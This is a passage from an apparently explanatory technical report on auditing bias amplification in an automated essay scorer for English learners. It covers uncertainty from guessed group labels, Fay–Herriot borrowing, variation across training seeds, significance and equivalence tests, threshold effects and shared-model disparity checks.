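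Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in data on car insurance prices in North Carolina, where they could compare guessed race with self-reported race. Guesses based on names and addresses mixed the groups together, which tended to shrink the estimated differences. But the guessing errors also varied with the income and racial make-up of an area and were still related to prices after the usual adjustments, so some differences came out too large. This can happen even when the guesses are highly accurate overall.

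An analyst who has only guessed group labels can still show how much errors in them might matter. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) does this for measures such as the miss rate when each person has an estimated probability of belonging to a group. The analyst chooses a plausible range for the average error in these probabilities, separately for the cases the model caught and the ones it missed. The method then calculates the range of miss rates consistent with those errors, and a bootstrap accounts for sampling error.

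In simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, larger samples reduced the sampling error but not the bias from wrong labels. Sampling error was still the larger of the two in most settings, and they expect it to dominate for small groups. Guesses of group membership also tend to be least accurate where data are scarcest. A common method that guesses race and ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods has an area under the curve of at least 0.93 for the four largest groups in the US, but only 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people, which is not far above chance.

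### Borrowing strength from other data

When more test answers are out of reach, an analyst can combine the few there are with related data. Survey statisticians call this small area estimation, and their standard tool is the Fay–Herriot model. Applied to exam questions, it would estimate the BiasAmp of a small question as

γ × (the question's own BiasAmp) + (1 − γ) × (the value predicted from the other questions), with γ = σ²/(σ² + *d*).

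Here *d* is the squared standard error of the question's own BiasAmp, and σ² is the variance of the true values around the prediction. A question with 200 English learners has a standard error of about 0.0133. If σ is about 0.004, the weight γ on the question's own BiasAmp is only 0.08. If that BiasAmp is −0.010 and the other questions average 0.012, the combined estimate is 0.010, close to the other questions' average. This is sensible if the questions are alike, but it would hide a question that really is different.

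The choice of data to borrow from therefore matters. In the worked example, the miss rate is 25% for English learners and 7.4% for everybody together. Pulling the first figure towards the second would shrink the difference the analyst is trying to measure. Borrowing from English learners' answers to other questions is safer. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can do this, designed for several customers who each test the same model on the same groups. Data from even one other customer improved the estimates, and with such data it was the only method that consistently beat both separate estimates for each group and a single overall average.

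*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) uses the data to set how much information to borrow, instead of using one fixed variance for every area. It is designed for large educational assessments, which often withhold results for small subgroups, but it estimates students' performance, not a scorer's errors.

Unlabelled cases can help too. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tested this on predictions of critical outcomes for hospital patients. Compared with using labelled cases alone, adding unlabelled ones cut the error in estimated performance by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

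Kawano and colleagues combine both ideas. They take an easily obtained prediction for every case, correct it by the average error on the labelled cases, and then apply the Fay–Herriot model. They tested the method on one language model's accuracy in 34 task types, with about 27 labelled questions per type. The typical error was 0.082 with the labelled questions alone, and pooling the task types without further information barely helped. The error fell to 0.059 when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and the grouping of task types into families.

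Poor predictions can increase the error, which rose to about 0.106 when the predictions came from a weak earlier model and nothing adjusted for its weakness. For exam answers, the predictions would probably come from another automatic scorer, which might well struggle with English learners' phrasing too. The correction removes the scorer's bias on average, but it relies on human scores for the rare group's own answers, and with three top-scoring answers it would be mostly noise.

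## Repeating the training and testing for significance

The error calculations in the previous section treat the scorer as a fixed model. Retraining it with another seed can widen the gap by a different amount for the same students.

### Why one run is not enough

On Question 1 of the exam data, the ten models that Wang and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 90.17%, with a standard deviation of 0.48 points. Their average BiasAmp was 0.0097, with a standard deviation nearly as large, at 0.0081. If BiasAmp follows a bell curve across seeds, the gap would narrow in about 12% of single runs on this question. The figure is 9% to 13% for Questions 3, 4 and 5, and close to zero for Question 2. Training one model per question would give a 38% chance of getting the wrong sign on at least one of the five.

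In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of instability on a larger scale. They trained a small neural network 50 times to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, using the same data split each time. They measured fairness by average odds, the mean of the differences between men and women in true positive and false positive rates. Average odds varied far more from run to run than the F1 score, their measure of overall performance. The variation persisted when they trained with methods designed to reduce bias.

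Wang and Russakovsky surveyed recent fairness papers from prominent machine-learning conferences and found that 25 of 48 reported a fairness result without error bars. They also compared three image networks on photographs of celebrities, with five runs each. The networks ranked consistently by average precision, a measure of performance, but their 95% confidence intervals for bias amplification overlapped, so the experiment could not show which network was fairer. The intervals were still narrow enough to show that bias amplification depended on the ratio of majority to minority images in the training data.

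### Data order and rare groups

When Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order of the training examples and changed the parameters' starting values, the fairness scores of different runs rose and fell together from one pass through the data to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting values and changed the order, the correlation was 0.04. They got similar results on two other datasets, with two other fairness measures and several training settings.

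The batches a model trained on most recently affect its fairness scores most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and trained them all a little further on the same sequence of batches. The more batches the models had shared, the closer their fairness scores were, whatever their earlier training. In another experiment, they rearranged a single pass through the training data so that its last batches had a chosen mix of labels for women. This shifted accuracy between the groups with little effect on overall accuracy, unless the mix was extreme.

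Predictions were least stable for the rarest subgroup, women with high incomes. After training had settled, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other subgroup. The model was also less certain about them, so a small change in the parameters was more likely to change a prediction.

This could plausibly explain why the exam scorer varies so much. The seven or so top-scoring answers by English learners in its training set fall at random among the 88 batches of each pass. None would fall in the last 20 batches in about one run in six, and three or more would in about one run in five. Nobody has tested whether BERT is affected by this as strongly as a small network trained on census data. Wang and colleagues lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) during training, which should weaken the influence of the last batches.

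Ganesh and colleagues propose a substitute for repeated training that takes less compute. If the latest data order determines the fairness score, the scores after successive passes of one run should vary about as much as the final scores of many runs. They compared the scores from passes 100 to 300 of one run with the final scores of 200 runs. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, gave a p-value of 0.712. They interpret this p-value as the probability that the distributions are the same, but it means only that the test did not detect a difference. The small maximum distance is better evidence that the distributions are similar.

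The substitute is useful for a model too large to train 50 times, but it suits the exam scorer badly. Ganesh and colleagues started measuring only after accuracy had been stable for a long time. The scorer trains for at most 20 passes and takes smaller and smaller steps, so its later passes would probably understate the variation between seeds. The scorer is also small enough to train ten times instead.

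### Training variation against test-set error

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly compared training variation with test-set sampling error, which is the uncertainty papers usually report, if they report any. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with six random seeds and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words it got wrong, for several ethnic groups. Black speakers had the highest error rate. Their rate spanned 4.68 percentage points across the seeds, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

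They also varied how strongly the model compresses the audio, using three seeds at each of three compression levels. The measure they had chosen in advance was the gap between ethnic groups relative to the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in that gap, and compression for 8.3%. But compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the age and gender gaps.

Enlarging the test set for accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but barely changed the standard deviation across seeds, which fell from 1.273 to 1.219. Ordinary validation also did not reveal the unstable runs. Error rates differed between seeds by only 0.04 points on test recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection. The seed that did best on the similar recordings did worst on the varied ones.

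Other recent results roughly agree. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)* reports that training variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar. The exam data fit this too, since the standard deviation of BiasAmp between seeds is 1.0 to 2.3 times the upper limit on test-set error from the previous section, depending on the question.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) seems to contradict this. The study repeated training 200 times for each source of randomness on five tasks, two of them with BERT. The choice of data caused the most variation. Starting values generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. But the study measured overall performance, which varies little between seeds, and a simple formula for the error from a finite test set explained most of the effect of the data. Gaps between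 groups depend on unstable predictions about a few people, so for them the seed can easily matter more than the choice of data.

Small groups and small training sets increase the variation between seeds. In *AIA² (2026)*, a study of data augmentation, most overall scores had a standard deviation below one point across five seeds, while scores for the worst-off group varied more. *GRAIN (2026)* reports that accuracy on a biomedical question set differed by more than 50 percentage points between the best and worst of ten seeds, and argues that instability is greatest when the data for adapting a model are scarce. The 1,400 answers in the exam experiment are scarce by that standard. More data do not always reduce the variation. Ginjala and colleagues found that seed variation rose by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours of speech, and that its dominance over the effect of compression mostly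 disappeared at 960 hours, where the recordings were also more varied.

Results for small groups vary more between training runs partly because they are based on fewer test examples. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models that differed only in their seed, having each choose between stereotyped sentences and their opposites. The share of stereotyped choices differed between seeds by at most 3.94 percentage points over all 1,677 sentence pairs, but by 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. That category has only 72 pairs, so 19.44 points is 14 pairs. If each model tossed a coin for every pair, the ten results would typically span about 18 points on 72 pairs and 3.8 points on 1,677. The number of pairs is therefore enough to explain the difference between the two ranges.

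Averaging over seeds is more reliable than picking a good one. Yahia and colleagues found that the least biased seeds on one test were not the least biased on another, and that the ranking changed during training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* trained language models with three seeds each. Some seeds gave bias scores near zero and others gave much higher ones, but the averages over seeds showed stable patterns.

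### The ten-seed test on the exam

Wang and colleagues ran a significance test on each question, as follows:

1. Train the scorer with ten seeds and compute BiasAmp for each model on the same test set.
2. Check whether the ten values are consistent with a normal distribution.
3. If they are, use a one-sample t-test. If not, use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the values by size, ignoring sign, and compares the ranks of the positive values with those of the negative ones.
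4. Reject the null hypothesis that BiasAmp is zero, in favour of the alternative that it is positive, if the p-value is small enough.

All five questions gave p-values below 0.01. Wang and colleagues do not report the individual p-values or which test they used for which question, but anyone can recompute the t statistic from their averages and standard deviations:

*t* = average / (standard deviation / √10).

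The denominator is the standard error of the average over seeds. With ten seeds, *t* must exceed 2.82 for a one-sided p-value below 0.01.

| Question | BiasAmp, average ± standard deviation | Standard error over seeds | *t* | 95% interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 ± 0.0081 | 0.0026 | 3.8 | 0.0039 to 0.0155 |
| 2 | 0.0132 ± 0.0039 | 0.0012 | 10.7 | 0.0104 to 0.0160 |
| 3 | 0.0073 ± 0.0066 | 0.0021 | 3.5 | 0.0026 to 0.0120 |
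| 4 | 0.0156 ± 0.0126 | 0.0040 | 3.9 | 0.0066 to 0.0246 |
| 5 | 0.0135 ± 0.0102 | 0.0032 | 4.2 | 0.0062 to 0.0208 |

The published result is significant on all five questions, and would also pass a two-sided test at the 1% level, which requires a t-statistic of 3.25. The normality check adds little because, with ten values, it detects only severe departures from a bell curve. The Wilcoxon test is a reasonable fallback, but it needs at least seven seeds to reach a one-sided p-value below 0.01. Even if every value is positive, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32 with five seeds and 1/1,024 with ten.

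### What the null hypothesis covers

The test concerns the average BiasAmp over all possible seeds, with everything else fixed. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that this training procedure, on this test set, widens the gap on average. Many things that could have varied between the ten runs were the same, or may have been.

| Source of variation | Did the ten runs vary it? | Does adding seeds reduce its error? |
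|---|---|---|
| Data order and starting values of the new layer | Yes | Yes |
| The 1% training sample | Not stated | Only if each seed gets a new sample |
| Test answers | No | No |
| The pre-trained BERT model | No | No |
| Settings such as the learning rate | No | No |

Test-set error is the easiest of these to estimate. All ten models scored the same test answers, so an unusual batch of students would shift all ten values in the same direction, and adding more seeds would not average out that shift. The upper limits on this error from the previous section, 0.0039 to 0.0054, are larger than the standard errors over seeds on every question. Combining the two errors (as the square root of the sum of their squares) and dividing BiasAmp by the result gives 1.7, 3.2, 1.4, 2.3 and 2.4 for Questions 1 to 5. At a one-sided 5% level, which requires about 1.64, Question 3 would no longer be significant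 and Question 1 would barely be. This calculation is pessimistic because it uses upper limits.

The training sample could matter as much as the seed. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they took a new 1% sample for each seed. If they did, the standard deviations in the table include its effect. If they reused one sample, an unrepresentative handful of top-scoring answers by English learners would affect every run. In that case, if changing the sample on Question 1 moved BiasAmp as much as changing the seed does, with a standard deviation of 0.0081, the standard error would be 0.0085 instead of 0.0026, and the measured 0.0097 would be only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

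Every run also began with the same released version of BERT, which itself came from one training run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their seeds. They used each version in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely the system's errors followed the gender balance of occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across versions, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%. A different BERT might therefore have produced a different BiasAmp on the exam, even averaged over many seeds.

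Comparing the five questions partly avoids this problem, because each question has its own training sample and test answers. All five averages are positive, which would happen with a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03, if positive and negative averages were equally likely. Unlike this sign test, a t-test on the five averages takes their sizes into account, and their spread reflects the combined variation from seeds, training samples and test answers. Their mean is 0.0119 with a standard error of 0.0015, so *t* is about 8, above the 3.75 needed for a one-sided p-value below 0.01. The 95% interval for the mean is 0.008 to 0.016.

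The five averages have a standard deviation of 0.0033, and variation between seeds alone would produce about 0.0028. Large errors from the training sample or test set, which were an earlier worry, therefore seem unlikely, although a standard deviation estimated from five values is very rough. The t-test assumes that the questions are independent, but they are not entirely, since they share a BERT model and some students may have answered more than one. Wang and colleagues chose the questions for their size, so the result may not extend to other kinds of questions. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for the average widening. The evidence for Questions 1 and 3 on their own is much weaker than "p < 0.01" suggests.

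An average over seeds describes a training procedure, but a state that uses a scorer uses one model. Sellam and colleagues draw this distinction between a procedure and the models it produces. On Question 4, a model one standard deviation above the average would have a BiasAmp of 0.028, and a model one standard deviation below it would have 0.003. To find out how a particular scorer treats students, one has to test that scorer, and the relevant uncertainty is test-set error. Many models are needed to find out whether training with few examples from English learners widens the gap.

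### A better design

Most improvements to the exam test take little extra computing. The one that takes the least is to give each run its own training sample. Ten runs on ten samples take no more computing than ten runs on one, and each large question has about 140,000 answers in its training portion, enough for 100 separate samples of 1,400. The table shows the standard error, excluding test-set error, for different ways of using ten runs. It assumes, as before, that the sample and the seed each contribute a standard deviation of 0.0081.

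| Training samples | Seeds per sample | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0063 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0036 |

Ten samples with one seed each give the most precise average. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible, because this makes the estimated average more precise for the same number of runs. Five samples with two seeds each are a little less precise, but they let the analyst estimate how much of the variation comes from the sample and how much from the seed.

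A testing company with few answers to a question has no spare ones. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest drawing a training set with replacement from the available answers, testing on those left out (typically about 37%), and repeating. As with cross-validation, every top-scoring answer by an English learner eventually appears in a test set. The repeats use overlapping data, so they are not independent, and an interval calculated as if they were will be too narrow.

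#### Resampling runs and test answers together

To include test-set error, the analyst can use the Multi-Bootstrap by Sellam and colleagues, which resamples training runs and test cases at the same time. It requires the scores that each of the ten models gives to every test answer. The method adds one step to the bootstrap from the previous section. After drawing each new test set, the analyst also draws ten runs with replacement from the original ten, computes BiasAmp for each drawn run on that test set, and averages the ten results. The 95% interval comes from the percentiles of these averages, as before.

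Resampling only the training seeds or only the test examples can change a conclusion. To reduce gender bias, Sellam and colleagues swapped pronouns in BERT's training text, either throughout training or only in some additional training at the end. Swapping throughout lowered the bias correlation from about 0.26 to 0.19. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test set, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the improvement was significant at the 0.05 level only when they resampled the seeds alone.

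*How Many Random Seeds? (2018)* warns that a bootstrap interval assumes there are enough runs to represent the underlying distribution. Resampling understates the standard error of the average by about 5% with ten runs and about 18% with three. With only a few runs, a t-based interval is safer, with test-set error added separately.

#### Pairing and the number of seeds

Comparing two training methods is noisier than comparing one with zero, because the results of both methods vary. According to Ginjala and colleagues, two single runs must differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) to exceed the difference that seeds alone would normally produce. On the exam questions, this threshold is a BiasAmp difference of 0.011 for Question 2 and 0.035 for Question 4. The average effect is 0.012.

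Pairing helps when the two methods share some of their randomness. With ten runs of each method, the analyst gives both methods the same training sample, seed and test set in each run, and analyses the ten differences instead of the two averages. In the study by Sellam and colleagues, the range of bias correlations for ordinary BERT models (0.1 to 0.7) overlapped with the range after the additional training (0.0 to 0.4). But the additional training started from the same 25 models and reduced the correlation in most of them. The paired analysis gave an average reduction of 0.162, with a p-value of 0.001.

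Sharing a seed number is not enough. If one method adds 20 answers to the training set, as some of the remedies for the exam scorer do, the same seed produces a different data order, which is probably the main source of variation. Pairing is still worthwhile because the methods share a training sample and test answers. One can check this by computing the correlation between the two methods' results across runs.

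The number of runs should be fixed before anyone sees the results, because adding seeds until the p-value drops below 0.05 will eventually produce a significant result from pure noise. An unpaired comparison needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation / *d*)² runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the two-sided 0.05 level. If BiasAmp has a standard deviation of 0.010, roughly that of Question 5, detecting a difference of 0.010 takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 0.005 takes about 63. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that the gap widened on these questions, but often too few to rank methods that differ by half a percentage point.

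Ginjala and colleagues estimated their standard deviations from six runs and consider the resulting seed requirements accurate only to an order of magnitude. For one accent measure, the formula gave 94 seeds, which they interpret as more than anyone will train. The requirement also changed by more than a factor of two when they changed the amount of training data, so a figure from one project should not be reused in another.

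#### Many tests

California's 2024–25 exam had 25 written-answer questions that counted. If a scorer widened the gap on none of them, testing each question at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm about 72% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. Testing two thresholds or several groups raises that chance further.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five questions and an overall level of 5%, each p-value has to be below 0.01, and Wang and colleagues report this for all five. Their baseline result therefore remains significant after the correction, as a test over seeds.

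The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict option for a long list of questions. It sorts the *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and counts the *k* smallest as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Ginjala and colleagues applied it to seven group comparisons, and the effect of compression remained significant in two of them, in opposite directions. They also chose one primary measure in advance and treated all other significance claims as secondary, which reduces the temptation to highlight the largest gap.

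#### Intervals, and what it takes to claim no amplification

A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. For this reason, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems (2024)* strongly recommends confidence intervals over tests at a fixed significance level. On the exam, Questions 2 and 4 both have p-values below 0.01, but the interval for Question 2 (0.0104 to 0.0160) is much more informative than the one for Question 4 (0.0066 to 0.0246) because it is narrower.

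A result that is not significant is weak evidence of fairness when the group is small. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that a test on a very large sample will instead flag trivial gaps as significant. They recommend equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug behaves almost identically to the original. The analyst first sets a tolerance, and the developer then has to show that the disparity lies within it.

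The usual version, known as TOST, consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether a true value above the upper tolerance can be rejected, and the other whether a true value below the lower tolerance can be. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. Huang and Hooker's audit procedure has three possible outcomes: pass, fail, and insufficient information. For BiasAmp, a scorer could pass if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fail if the whole interval is outside it. Any other result would count as insufficient information.

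With a tolerance of ±0.010, and counting only the variation between seeds, Question 2 would fail because its 90% interval, 0.011 to 0.015, is entirely above the tolerance. For the other four questions, the average widening is clearly above zero, but the intervals contain 0.010, so there would be insufficient information to tell whether the widening exceeds the tolerance.

Wang and colleagues' claim that their synthetic answers removed the under-prediction on Question 1 needs this kind of test. With those answers, BiasAmp was −0.0014, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The 90% interval over ten seeds is about −0.006 to 0.004, which is within the tolerance of ±0.010. Adding the upper limit on test-set error widens the interval to about −0.011 to 0.008, and its lower end is then outside the tolerance.

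The tolerance is a policy choice, and 0.010 is probably too generous for this exam because English learners earn so few top scores. A tolerance of 0.005 would be easier to defend. Even with no variation between seeds and a true BiasAmp of zero, the standard error from the test set would have to be below about 0.003 for the 90% interval to fit within that tolerance. The upper limits on this standard error for the current test sets are 0.004 to 0.005, so certifying a fair scorer might well require a larger test set.

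## Checking for causes other than a rare group

A significance test over seeds can show that a training procedure widens the gap, but not why. In the exam experiments, all ten runs on a question had the same shortage of top-scoring English learners, so comparing those runs cannot show whether the shortage was the cause. Other causes can widen a gap just as reliably, and some do so even when the groups are the same size or the data is unlimited. Some checks for these causes need only the probabilities that the model already computes, while others require training new models.

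### Turning probabilities into decisions

Most classifiers estimate a probability and then turn it into a yes or no. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that this last step can greatly widen a gap between groups. In its example, a company knows only its applicants' gender and has so far hired 49% of the women and 51% of the men. The best possible estimates are therefore 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. The yes-or-no rule with the fewest errors accepts anyone with a probability of at least one half, so it rejects every woman and accepts every man. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100, although neither group is rare and the estimates are exactly right.

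Plecko and Bareinboim define the "margin complement" as the decision minus the probability. It is −0.49 for each woman and +0.49 for each man, a difference of 0.98. Adding the 0.02 already in the hiring records gives the whole gap of 1.

A company can widen a gap this way without using gender. Suppose 60% of men and 50% of women have a PhD, and the company has hired 60% of applicants with a PhD and 10% of those without, whatever their gender. It has then hired 40% of the men and 35% of the women. The rule with the fewest errors accepts everyone with a PhD and nobody else, which doubles the gap from 5 points to 10. Plecko and Bareinboim discuss a similar case, and argue that regulators should decide whether a company may let rounding widen a gap that it can otherwise justify.

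Real classifiers usually have more information than this. Leino and colleagues give a formula for the best possible classifier when the features are independent and follow a bell curve in each class, with the same spread in both. It needs the base rate *p* (the share of positive cases) and the distance *D* between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. The classifier predicts "positive" for a share of cases equal to

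1 − (1 − *p*) × Φ(β + *D*/2) − *p* × Φ(β − *D*/2), with β = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D*,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Leino and colleagues define bias amplification as this share minus *p*.

Take two groups with base rates of 25% and 50%, and let *D* be 0.5 in both, so that the classes overlap heavily. For the 25% group, β is 1.099/0.5 = 2.197, and the predicted share is 1 − 0.75 × Φ(2.447) − 0.25 × Φ(1.947) ≈ 1 − 0.75 × 0.993 − 0.25 × 0.974 ≈ 0.012. For the 50% group, β is 0 and the predicted share stays at 0.5. The gap between the groups grows from 0.25 in the base rates to about 0.49 in the predictions. More data would not remove this amplification, because the formula already describes the best possible classifier.

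The widening shrinks quickly as the classes move apart:

| Distance *D* | Predicted rate, 25% group | Predicted rate, 50% group | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 50% | 23.8 points |
| 1 | 11.0% | 50% | 14.0 points |
| 2 | 21.4% | 50% | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 24.1% | 50% | 0.9 points |

Correcting the widening lowers accuracy. At a distance of 0.5, the classifier correctly classifies 75.1% of the 25% group. If it lowered its cut-off until it predicted "positive" for 25% of them, its accuracy would drop to 68.8%. Leino and colleagues therefore call this kind of amplification unavoidable.

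They also found it in real data that roughly fit their assumptions. In a diabetes dataset with a distance of 1.15, 66% of cases belonged to the more common class, and a simple classifier over-predicted that class by 8 points, compared with 9 from the formula. In a drug use dataset with a distance of 0.86, 78% of cases belonged to the more common class, and the classifier over-predicted it by 12 points, compared with 16 from the formula.

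Applying the formula to each group separately assumes that the classifier can tell the groups apart. If it cannot, and the features look the same in both groups apart from the base rate, it has to use one cut-off for everybody. With equal group sizes and a distance of 0.5, it would then predict "positive" for 13% of the 25% group and 16% of the 50% group. The gap between the groups would be 3 points in the predictions, compared with 25 points in the base rates.

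At the exam's rates, rounding probably explains little of the widening. In the worked example from the BiasAmp calculation, the raters gave high scores to 8% of English learners and 30% of other students. At a distance of 3, the optimal classifier is about as accurate as the model in that example. It predicts high scores for 7.0% and 29.3%, which widens the gap by 0.003, while the model widens it by 0.017. With rates of 4% and 20%, the same distance narrows the gap by 0.002. Both rates are well below one half, so rounding lowers both. Scores for real answers won't follow neat bell curves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

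### Comparing probabilities and resetting the threshold

An analyst can measure the effect of rounding directly. For each group, average the probabilities that the model gives to the top score, then subtract one average from the other. This probability gap splits BiasAmp into two parts:

BiasAmp = (probability gap − raters' gap) + (prediction gap − probability gap).

The part in the second pair of brackets comes from rounding, which accounts for all 98 points in the hiring example. In the worked exam example, suppose the model gave the top score an average probability of 0.071 for English learners and 0.304 for other students. The probability gap would be 0.233, so 0.013 of the widening would already be in the probabilities and 0.004 would come from rounding. Wang and colleagues don't report this split, although their scorer computes a probability for every score.

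The check can fail if the model is overconfident. A network that has nearly memorised 1,400 answers tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when it is wrong, so rounding them changes almost nothing. The analyst should first recalibrate the probabilities on the validation set, so that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 earn the top score.

A large rounding effect does not rule out rarity as a cause. A model that has seen few top-scoring English learners may give their good answers a probability of 0.45, where a better-trained model would give 0.8. Repeating the comparison with a model trained on all 140,000 answers would show whether that uncertainty comes from a lack of examples.

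A misplaced threshold can also produce measured amplification, as it did with the COCO photographs before Wang and Russakovsky reset it. The model had labeled 75.6% of the pictures as showing men, although men appeared in only 71.2%. Resetting the threshold so that the two shares matched removed almost all the measured amplification. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts the predictions to keep them close to the proportions in the training data, had reduced it only from 0.040 to 0.021. However, that threshold was for predicting gender, which an exam scorer doesn't do.

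For the exam, the same procedure would work as follows:

1. Find the share of validation answers that the raters gave the top score. Wang and Russakovsky take this share from the training set, but a sample of 1,400 answers is typically off by about a percentage point.
2. Rank all validation answers by the model's probability for the top score, and set the cut-off so that the same share lies above it.
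3. Apply that cut-off to the test set and compute BiasAmp again.

Changing the cut-off would achieve little in the worked example, because the model gave only 18 more high scores than the raters did. Even if the new cut-off removed 18 high scores, all from other students, BiasAmp would fall only from 0.017 to 0.014. A new cut-off would not help the imaginary company either, because any single cut-off accepts everybody, nobody or only the men.

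*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) recommends a separate cut-off for each protected group, as an alternative to adding artificial training examples. If each cut-off matches the raters' rate in its group, BiasAmp is zero by construction and can't help with diagnosis, but the miss rates still can. If the miss rate for English learners falls to about the level for other students, the model had ranked the answers sensibly and the original cut-off caused the problem. If it stays near 25%, the model ranks many of their good answers too low. Separate cut-offs are harder to defend for issuing scores than for diagnosis, because two students whose answers have the same probability could get different marks.

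Amplification after training can also occur in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in a series of steps. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), when only the number of steps changed, using few weakened a link between two attributes in the training data, and using many strengthened it.

### One model for two different groups

A shared model can widen the gap between groups of equal size if it finds one group's cases easier than the other's. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, test for this by comparing it with separate models:

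1. Take the same number of examples from each group, with the same mix of labels where possible.
2. Train a model on each group alone, and subtract the test accuracy for the harder group from that for the easier one. This is the estimated disparity.
3. Train one model on both groups and subtract again. This is the observed disparity.
4. Divide the observed disparity by the estimated one. The result, *k*, is above 1 if sharing a model widens the gap.

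If the separate models are right 95% and 85% of the time and the shared model 94% and 82%, the gap grows from 10 points to 12, so *k* is 12/10 = 1.2. The ratio is unstable when the separate models perform almost equally well. If their accuracies differ by one point and the shared model's differ by two, *k* is 2, although the gap has grown by only one point.

Bell and Sagun built their test tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In one task, the model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. ResNet-18 learned to classify every training picture in both groups correctly. On new pictures, however, it was still less accurate on the hard group, and the gap was larger than expected from the separate models. Across 30 such tasks, *k* was 1.19 ± 0.12. For LeNet, a much simpler network, it was 0.84 ± 0.04,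 but the simpler networks were inaccurate overall and may have done about equally badly on both groups.

They found the same pattern in photographs of faces. They trained ResNet-18 to guess people's ages, using equal numbers of pictures for each annotated race and the same mix of ages. It was least accurate for faces annotated as Black. The accuracy gap between this group and every other group but one was wider than with a separate model for each group, while gaps measured against faces annotated as white were narrower. Adding pictures of faces annotated as Black reduced the disparity even though the group had not been rare, so an improvement after adding data does not prove that rarity was the cause.

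Subramonian and colleagues use the same ratio, with test errors in place of accuracy. Their theory predicts values above 1 for groups of equal size, even when the data contain no misleading cues. In their theory, amplification can occur without a rare group if the groups differ in other ways, such as in how the features relate to the outcome.

Sharing a model can also narrow the gap. Subramonian and colleagues coloured digits red or green at random and trained networks to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. When they trained a separate model for each colour, the error rates were very different, because the green model learned from much noisier labels. A shared model did about equally well on both colours, since what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones. If human raters were less consistent about English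 learners' answers, a shared scorer might help those students in the same way.

Guo and colleagues came closest to running this check on the exam. They trained one BERT model without any answers by English learners, but on as many answers in total as their other BERT models. The table compares this model with the human raters.

| English learners' answers per question | Median gap in average scores, human raters | Median gap, model trained only on other students |
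|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 0.539 | 0.549 |
| About 1,000 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| About 200 | 0.490 | 0.431 |

None of the differences was significant, and on the smallest questions the gap narrowed. These results are evidence against the idea that a lack of English learners in the training data is enough to widen the gap, but the evidence is limited because the study used few questions and average scores. Guo and colleagues also reported accuracy for all students together, so their results can't be used to calculate *k*.

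The five large questions allow a sharper test, because each should have about 500 or more top-scoring English learners in its training portion. An analyst could draw 1,000 answers from each group with the same mix of scores, for example 20% with the top score. The analyst could then train one model per group, a shared model on all 2,000 answers, and another shared model on 500 answers from each group, to rule out an effect of training set size. The miss rate is the best measure to compare, because the artificial mix of scores would distort the predicted rates.

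If the shared models treat English learners worse than the separate models do, sharing is a cause. If the separate model for English learners misses more top-scoring answers than the one for other students, English learners' answers are harder for BERT to score. Either result would show that the bias has a cause other than rarity.

### A group that is easier to recognise than the answer

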